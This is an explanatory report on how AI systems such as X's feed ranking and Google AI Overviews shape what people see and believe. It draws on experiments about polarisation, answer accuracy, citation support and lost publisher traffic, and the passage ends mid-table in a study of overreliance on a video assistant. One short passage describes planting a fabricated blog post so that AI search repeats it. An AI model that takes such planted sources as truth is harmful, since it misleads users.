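# Societal-Scale Risks from AI Systems That Mediate Human Perception, Evaluation and Memory

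## What it means for AI to mediate perception, evaluation and memory

AI systems now mediate a good deal of what people see, judge and remember. *Mediation* here means that an AI system stands between people and something they would otherwise see, judge or remember by other means. For example, a search engine writes a summary above its links, a chatbot recommends one health plan over another, and a meeting assistant produces the minutes. People could instead read the pages, compare the plans or take notes themselves. Psychologists, media researchers and AI safety researchers all study the effects of mediation, often under different names.

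### The three functions

*Perception* here means selecting and summarizing the information that reaches a person or institution. *Evaluation* means comparing, scoring or recommending options. *Memory* means writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting records, and it includes what people themselves recall.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | For a person | For an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
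| Perception | Posts, articles, messages or readings, usually more than anyone could get through | A feed, a summary or an answer | Asking a chatbot what parliament did today | A ministry's digest of letters from the public |
| Evaluation | Options, facts about each, and some standard for preferring one | A score, a ranking or a recommendation | Asking whether to accept a job offer | A bank's credit scores |
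| Memory | Events, conversations, decisions and older records | A file or a search result, or nothing, if someone deleted the record | Finding an old message through an assistant | Minutes, patient notes, case files |

The boundaries between perception, evaluation and memory are sometimes unclear, so a system's category depends on how its output is used. A news feed scores posts, which sounds like evaluation, but the score determines what someone sees, so it belongs to perception. A bank's score determines who gets a loan, so it belongs to evaluation. A search through old case files also selects information, but it counts as memory because it selects from what the institution has already recorded. In doubtful cases, the system can be classified by the work people would have to take over if it were switched off.

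*From Data to Wisdom* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its framework distinguishes the knowledge-related functions that people, institutions and AI systems can all perform, and examines how those functions depend on one another, leaving aside the inner mechanisms of an AI agent. One can therefore ask what changes when software takes over a clerk's job without first establishing how the software works internally.

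The three functions also fit roles that researchers think AI could take on. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes AI journalists that synthesise events as they happen, companions that guide life choices, and archivists that reorganise stores of knowledge and so affect what later generations can find. According to the paper, whether AI takes on these roles depends on how much autonomy people grant it. Simpler versions of all three are already in use.

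### A city water agency

In a fictional example of the model, a city water agency receives several hundred messages from residents in an ordinary week, by phone, app and email, reporting leaks, low pressure and brown water.

- The *complaint system* groups these messages by problem and neighbourhood and writes a summary for the operations manager each morning. This is perception.
- The *repair system* takes the possible repairs, along with their costs, the age of the pipes and the complaint summary, and ranks them. The manager can change the order before the crews go out. This is evaluation.
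- The *records system* writes a case file for every complaint and repair. When an engineer wants to know what happened on a certain street two winters ago, it searches the files and returns an answer. This is memory.

A week's repairs can go ahead without anyone at the agency reading a complaint in full, though the manager is free to do so. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes similar delegation already in use, with AI systems screening job applicants, determining loan approvals and curating information flows with little human involvement.

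### What differs from an editor, a search engine or an archive

People already saw the world through filters before AI. Editors chose the front page, search engines ordered the links, and archivists decided which records to keep. If AI has changed this, the change must be in the details of how the filtering works.

Generative AI can adapt content to the individual more closely than earlier media could. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page. Social media feeds choose different items for different people but leave the items as their authors wrote them. A generative system, which produces new text or images, can also change the items themselves. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), it can shift the emphasis, supply a new justification or restate an argument in words that suit the conversation, in response to what the user has just typed.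 The paper offers this as a hypothesis about design, with no measured comparison of effects. Users do seem to be giving these systems more to adapt to. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times longer than traditional ones. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to draw on a user's history over long periods, perhaps years.

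Exchanges with a chatbot are also private. When a newspaper misreports a strike, a rival paper and the union can both respond because they can see the report. A chatbot's answer about the strike reaches one person, so others don't know there is anything to contest. In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Riva (2025) connects this to the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason badly alone and better when others criticise their arguments. Such criticism needs some shared facts, which Riva fears personalised information will erode. Riva relies on theory and illustrative scenarios, so the size of the effect is unknown.

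Users may also be less on guard. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot. This lower resistance may also have benefits, since the same research found preliminary evidence that hearing the other side's case from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards that side.

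People have always taken private advice from friends and relatives without newspapers being able to rebut it, but those advisers are numerous and make different mistakes. Chatbots also advise people in private, but their answers come from a small number of underlying models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the measurement firm Comscore for seven AI assistants in the United States. In June 2026, ChatGPT received 50% of all prompts and Google's Gemini 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. ChatGPT is losing share, but the two companies still handle four in five prompts. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. Brand shares may even understate the concentration, because other companies build their own products on the same models. No older medium closely matches this combination of private conversations and a few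 shared sources.

One system can perform several functions at once. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) distinguishes curation (choosing and ranking content) from generation, but notes that a single system may do both. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the self, contrasts the older habit of comparing several sources with using a chatbot, which combines search, filtering and explanation into one fluent synthesis, where the user cannot easily tell what evidence was left out.

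Companies' products show the same merging. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference, lists an always-on personal agent, an interface through which a model picks among preset options in a fraction of a second, and a new type of document where people and agents research and write plans together. The water agency could plausibly buy all three of its systems from one supplier, or from three suppliers that license the same model.

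### AI as cognitive infrastructure

Riva calls search engines, recommender systems and language models "cognitive infrastructure". The term borrows from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who observed that infrastructure embodies standards, builds on what people installed before, and goes unnoticed until it breaks. Riva notes that these systems differ from water pipes, which carry water passively, because they filter what they carry before anyone starts to deliberate. To study something so hard to notice, Riva proposes breakdown experiments, in which researchers let people get used to AI assistance, withdraw it, and observe what those people can no longer do.

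Record systems mediate perception as much as feeds do. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) draws on research into classification to argue that systems for representing information shape what people can see and act on, as well as storing that information. For example, a clinic whose forms have no field for occupation will struggle to discover that its asthma patients all work at the same bakery. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) applies the idea to schools, where AI increasingly mediates how students assess their own understanding and decide what to learn. It argues that such infrastructure should be publicly governed, whoever owns it, so that people can inspect and modify the structures behind an assessment.

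Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count "infrastructure" among the borrowed analogies that have led AI policy astray. They argue that if regulators think of AI as something like electricity, they look at each use separately and neglect who holds power upstream. They would instead treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, a claim about function that does not imply personhood. They have a point about responsibility, because a company's design choices affect what a summary leaves out, and calling AI infrastructure can make those choices seem like routine technical details. The term is still useful for describing people's dependence on AI and how easily they forget that the system is there.

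### How many people use these systems, and why

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion users in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese edition of its conference recap. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report, specifies that the figure refers to weekly ChatGPT users and adds that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products. Rijo reports that Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. According to Google figures in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, more than 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, and more than a billion use AI Mode.

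These are the companies' own counts. They overlap, mix weekly with monthly use, and are weak evidence of how much people rely on the answers. The count for AI Overviews presumably includes everyone whose search triggered one, whether or not they wanted it. Even so, well over a billion people regularly encounter information in a form composed by an AI system.

People mostly let AI systems mediate what they learn because it helps. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), though critical, acknowledges that the central appeal is being able to "just ask" without first learning a specialist's tools or vocabulary. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) cites an AI assistant that wrote simplified summaries of judicial opinions and helped non-experts understand the key features of a ruling. Few of those readers would otherwise have worked through the full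 text, so without the summary they would probably have known nothing about the ruling.

People turn to AI systems partly because they are convenient and partly because they seem kind. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health valued their constant availability, personalisation and compassion, and sometimes preferred them to health professionals. They also frequently made health decisions based only on the chatbot's information. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems*, an essay from a European think tank, groups the needs behind such use under five verbs: comprehend, connect, create, communicate and cope. Its concern begins when a system displaces a person's capacity to do these things instead of supporting it.

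Institutions have their own reasons to use AI, most obviously the volume of information they handle. The water agency's manager cannot read several hundred messages a week and also run the agency. Before the complaint system, the manager learned about the city from a clerk's tally and the residents who phoned most often. A fair assessment of AI mediation has to compare it with those sources, not with perfect knowledge. Some adoption is less voluntary. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* describes organisational and market pressures that are making AI use a baseline expectation of productivity, so workers may delegate because their employer assumes they will.

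### When every system works as intended

*Value alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the research, defines it similarly. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in distinguishing five possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The complaint system might follow its instructions exactly and still serve the residents' interests poorly if whoever wrote the instructions forgot something.

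Großmann also warns that if people may reconstruct the intention after they have seen the result, they can call almost any harm unintended, and misalignment becomes an explanation for everything. A system therefore works as intended when it does what its builders and operators set out in advance for it to do.

A *societal-scale risk* is a risk of harm to a whole society or to the institutions it depends on. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) include harms to individuals and groups if these are widespread enough. They argue that a system does not have to be misaligned to cause such harm. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from different companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market in minutes, with no one in particular responsible.

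Systems that each work as intended can still leave a society seeing, judging or remembering badly. Großmann's general explanation is that the alignment of the parts does not carry over to the whole, but the details depend on how perception, evaluation and memory each affect beliefs and decisions. The flash crash is reassuring in one respect, because prices fell visibly and people could intervene afterwards and reverse the damage. But if the water agency's summaries, rankings and files all went wrong together, its staff would be looking for the fault in those same sources unless someone inspected the pipes.

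## Perception: how ranked feeds choose what people see

A ranked feed is a list of posts that software orders separately for each user. Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) all have one. They rely mainly on *engagement ranking*, which puts the posts a user is most likely to like, reply to or look at for a long time at the top. Researchers have tested such feeds on tens of thousands of users, and the results seem to conflict largely because the experiments changed different things.

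### How X builds a feed

In August 2026 X published the code behind "For You", the default feed in its app. The release included the weights that determine how much each kind of reaction counts, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger who went through the code with AI help describes how it handles a request. Leaving aside caching and advertisements, the process has seven steps:

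1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a retrieval model picks these by matching posts to the user's recent behaviour and longer-term profile.
2. A ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the probability that this user will like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.
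3. The system combines the predictions into a score and then adjusts it. For example, it multiplies a stranger's score by 0.75, and it marks down an author's second and third posts so that one person cannot fill the feed.
4. It keeps the top 50 posts and removes any that break its visibility rules, which are stricter for strangers than for accounts the user follows.
5. It displays 35 of them.
6. It logs what the user does next.
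7. X trains the ranking model on records of this kind, so later predictions reflect what people reacted to before.

The score in step 3 starts as a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the weight X gives to that action. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. The formula applies these weights to the chance that a particular viewer will take each action, not to the number of likes or reports a post already has, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. The chance that a viewer will report a post is usually tiny, so the weight has to be large to have any effect.

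Suppose two posts compete for the top of a user's feed. One is a holiday photo from a friend who follows the user back, and the other is a stranger's insult to the party the user votes for. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with a reply weight of 5 | Score if the friend's reply weight is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
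| Friend's photo | 20% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30 |
| Stranger's insult | 4% | 4% | (0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04) × 0.75 = 0.165 | 0.165 |

With the ordinary reply weight, the insult ranks first, even after the discount for strangers. The photo ranks first when the reply weight for the friend is 20, although the user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same.

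X made roughly this change in July 2026, adding 15 to the reply weight for certain posts between people who follow each other, which raised it from 5 to 20. In a post that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger, and that the new weight cut it by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for that figure, and he called the change a "15x boost" although the weight rose fourfold.

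Published code is limited evidence. Outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run the same version, and platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out about an earlier release. The weights also don't show which posts the model expects people to react to. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), a researcher argues that X's owner, Elon Musk, no longer needs programmers to write a right-wing slant into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Researchers have to study real feeds and their users to find out whether a feed has a slant and whether it matters.

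### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this option and was run without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. They then randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

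The design amounts to two experiments. About 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched the algorithm on. About 3,800 had started on the algorithmic feed, and roughly half switched it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

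- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (about 25% did, against 20%)
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. That is small for one person but could matter across an electorate.

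People's views of events in the news changed, but the researchers detected no change in which party people supported or in *affective polarisation*, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. The changes in views seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample cannot explain this result, since the group whose algorithm was switched off was about three times larger than the group whose algorithm was switched on.

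Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the top 100 posts in both of their feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feeds but 11% of the algorithmic ones. The share of posts from political activists was 22% in the chronological feeds and 27% in the algorithmic ones, and the share of conservative posts of all kinds was 15% and 17%. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, and so still sees much of what the algorithm introduced.

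This explanation fits the data, but the researchers could not test it directly because they did not randomise whom people followed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently, perhaps because they care more about control. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured traits could still contribute. The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023.

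### The Meta experiments and the filter bubble

During the 2020 US election, academics ran a set of experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

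The X results suggest a narrower reading of the Meta experiment, because it only switched the algorithm off. It could detect what ranking was adding at the time, on top of the accounts people already followed, but not how earlier ranking had influenced which accounts they followed or the opinions they had already formed. It also left out any effect of ranking on what people write. If angry posts do well, authors may write more of them, and these then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, raise this point about the Meta study and acknowledge the same gap in their own work.

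A second Meta experiment tested the *filter bubble*, the idea that personalised ranking encloses people in views they already hold. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the three-month study of 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers lowered the ranking of everything the treatment group would see from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources supplied 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

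The experiment was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The shifts on X were between 0.08 and 0.12, on different questions, so the experiment could have missed effects on Facebook almost that large. The replacement posts also came mostly from politically neutral sources, with only a modest increase in posts from the other side. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect from cutting like-minded content by a third, but weaker evidence about what would happen if people saw many more opposing views.

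Nyhan and colleagues also had data on the feeds of all active adult Facebook users in the United States. These data are the better evidence that filter bubbles were overstated. The median user got 50% of their content from like-minded sources and 15% from opposing ones. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. News and explicitly political posts each made up around 7% of what the median user saw. Most people's feeds favour their own side but don't show only that side, and most of the content is neither news nor politics. Gauthier and colleagues cite similar findings for Google's search engine and YouTube.

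On X, the ranking may even weaken filter bubbles. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. That is still a small share, and the algorithm also promoted activists from the user's own side. But the increase suggests that a feed can influence people by showing them the other side, particularly if it selects the posts most likely to provoke arguments.

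### What people react to and what they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users, then asked each user about every post. Posts in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Readers slightly preferred the algorithmic feed overall, but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

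Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap using people's values. They surveyed 715 US users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and had a language model label the values in posts. On a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a replication.

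Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things that annoy them. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Bier's account of ragebait supports this explanation. But the study was observational, and its data on individual behaviour came from 961 reactions by 149 people, so the evidence about replies is limited.

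One possible remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking the roughly twenty posts each person had rated. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. This ranking might therefore bring feeds closer to a filter bubble than engagement ranking does. The simulated feed avoided much of this problem when the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards opponents. However, twenty posts is a very small pool, and about half of them came from the engagement ranking.

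What people say they want from a feed may also depend on how they are asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes young adults who, when researchers asked what an ideal feed should contain, judged the feed as a whole, weighing its diversity and balance. Someone might reject every post from the other party when asked about each one separately and still want a feed that includes some of them.

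### Reordering feeds to reduce hostility

Other researchers have changed the ranking to reduce hostility directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024, later published in *Science*). A language model scored political posts on eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four of them. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the first three days served as a baseline.

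The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the opposing party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Ranking the flagged posts lower raised warmth by 2.1 degrees, and adding more of them lowered it by 2.5. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in US polarisation. But the confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result). Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly.

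In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last and whether they extend beyond X. They assigned 9,386 people to either a control group or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another did this but also demoted toxic posts. Others added news from credible outlets, or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them.

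Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees. The full index of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The 2020 Facebook experiment could not have detected an effect that small, so the two results are compatible. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

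Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such rankings, since the extension did not change feeds on phones and gave people no reason to post differently. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The rankings seem to take little user time away from the platforms. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

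## Perception: AI answers in place of sources

An AI search engine mediates perception more than a ranked feed does, because many users read its answer instead of the pages behind it. Most of the evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews.

### From a question to an answer

Google does not publish the full workings of AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe them as summaries that a version of Google's Gemini model writes from supporting web pages. A system of this kind has roughly five steps, and errors can enter at each one. A New York Times report, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), gives the example of someone asking when Bob Marley's home became a museum:

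1. The system interprets the query. Here, the user wants a date.
2. It retrieves pages. The ones it went on to cite were a Facebook post by Marley's daughter, a travel blog and Wikipedia's article on the museum.
3. It selects passages. The Facebook post did not mention the opening, the blog was inexact, and the Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987.
4. It writes one text. The overview gave the year as 1987.
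5. It attaches links, in this case to all three pages.

The right year is 1986. Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day, but the overview did not link to that report. Someone who read only the overview could not tell that its sources conflicted or that a better one existed.

Small differences in wording change the sources behind AI answers more than they change ordinary search results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by writing "what's" for "what is". They compared the sources returned on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same list in the same order). For AI Overviews, the score was 0.69 when they ran an identical query twice and 0.49 when they ran the edited version. For ordinary results, the scores were 0.86 and 0.74. When the sources changed, the text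 of the overview tended to change too, so two people with the same question can get different answers without knowing it.

Google also decides which queries get an overview. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries, while Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of trending queries. Companies rarely announce changes in which queries get AI answers, but Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) measured one in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%.

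AI overviews often link to different pages than the ordinary search results do. Grossman and colleagues found that, of the pages appearing in either list, only 18% on average appeared in both. Researchers disagree about whether the overviews' sources are worse. Xu and colleagues rated them as more credible than the other results on the page (0.73 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1), partly because fewer came from social media. Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources in AI results than in ordinary ones. The two teams used different queries, dates and credibility ratings, any of which could explain the conflict.

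People can also plant false sources for AI systems to use. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, Google named him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs. Google replied that most such examples rely on searches nobody would really make. That is a fair point about the hot-dog search, but people also make unusual searches about small companies and rare illnesses, where few other pages exist to outweigh a planted one.

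Even when retrieval works, the system can contradict a source it found or rely on a bad one. It found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but wrote that there was no record of his induction. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues received an overview that named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical account made that claim.

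A single AI-written answer also tends to obscure disagreement. When Grossman and colleagues entered debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming, a third of the overviews opened with a yes or a no, though some of these gave the other side further down. An ordinary results page would have listed several pages taking different positions and named the publisher of each.

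### Whether answers are right and links support them

Researchers test whether an AI answer is true separately from whether the linked pages support it, because either can be the case without the other.

At the New York Times's request, the AI start-up Oumi put 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. A language model compared each AI overview with the known answer. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved to a newer Gemini model. But the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In February, 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

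Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. The errors probably matter little, since Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA result on a version that Google itself corrected, according to Oumi. The second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so overviews probably do better on everyday questions. The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is unreliable for the same reason, and it also seems to assume that every Google search produces an overview. Neither objection explains why support fell, because both rounds drew on the same questions.

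Xu and colleagues measured support on queries that people were actually making. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending queries and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into about 98,000 single claims and to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims:

- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim.
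- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other.

Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts, but the 11% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and if all of those pages supported the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Support was highest for health queries, at 95% of claims. Citing more credible sites made almost no difference to whether claims were supported, so better retrieval alone would not solve the problem.

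Oumi found support for 67% of claims, whereas Xu and colleagues found support for 89%. Oumi asked harder questions and checked only the passages that the links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues checked the whole page. Oumi's test is closer to what readers do when they click a link and look at the highlighted sentence. The company sells tools for building models that detect unsupported claims, so it has a financial interest in finding them.

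Bad links can do more harm than no links. Aral and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, in which links made people trust AI search answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

### Fewer visits and lost income

Many people who read AI answers never open the links. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, half the rate of those who saw none (Fortune, 2025). But Google shows summaries for particular kinds of query, and people might click less on those anyway.

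In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one group. For a second group, it hid any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode for all searches.

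PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the results from the paper's June revision. They cover searches for which Google would normally have shown an overview, except for satisfaction, which is each person's rating of Google overall:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, excluding adverts | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches that ended without such a click | 73% | 54% |
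| Satisfaction with Google, out of 5 | about 4 | about 4 |

Google's AI overviews reduced clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. On searches where Google would not have shown an overview, the groups with and without access to overviews behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. People with overviews did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Both groups spent about as long on the sites they visited and were about as likely to leave immediately, which does not support Google's argument that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

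The satisfaction result suggests that people would hardly miss AI Overviews, at least over two weeks. Overviews could still be useful, because the experiment did not test what people learned, and a person can be as satisfied with a wrong answer as with a right one. The AI Mode group clicked even less and rated Google about a point lower. But many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension, and people who choose AI Mode may well like it more than people who are made to use it.

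Across all searches, including those without an overview, the paper's April draft gives 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without them, a fall of about 19%. Publishers lose advertising and subscription income when visits fall. Xu and colleagues found display adverts on at least half of the pages that overviews cited. Links inside the overviews replace little of the lost traffic, since they accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. Clicks on the adverts that Google sells on its results page did not measurably change.

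AI answers depend on the web pages they replace. If publishers earn less as a result, they may produce less, which would leave AI systems with poorer material to summarise. Nobody has yet measured such a decline in quality, but some publishers have started to withhold their work. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Google's Gemini model never cited, and all 21 block Google from using their pages for Gemini. AI Overviews can still draw on sites that block Gemini, but cite them less often than ordinary search lists them.

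The UK's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would restore much traffic, because an overview written from other sites would still keep readers from clicking. Licence fees would replace some of the lost income, but large publishers can negotiate better terms than small ones, and both would come to depend more on Google. Agarwal and Sen also suggest making source links more prominent, which fits their finding that only overviews at the very top of the page reduced clicks.

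### What readers come to believe

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages about publicly debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes toward the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 60th. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle slightly increased its effect on attitudes.

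The experiment shows that a one-sided paragraph on a results page can sway people. Because the comparison group saw no summary, the experiment doesn't show whether it matters that an AI system wrote the paragraph. A newspaper extract in the same place might have swayed people just as much.

An experiment with video shows the effect of false answers more clearly. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people factual questions whose answers were in short YouTube videos, on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant with access to them. For part of the group with the assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

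The helpful assistant saved time, about 10% with videos under a minute and 25% with longer ones. It also made answers more accurate, especially for people who had not watched the relevant part of the video. With the longer videos, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% correct | 50% correct |
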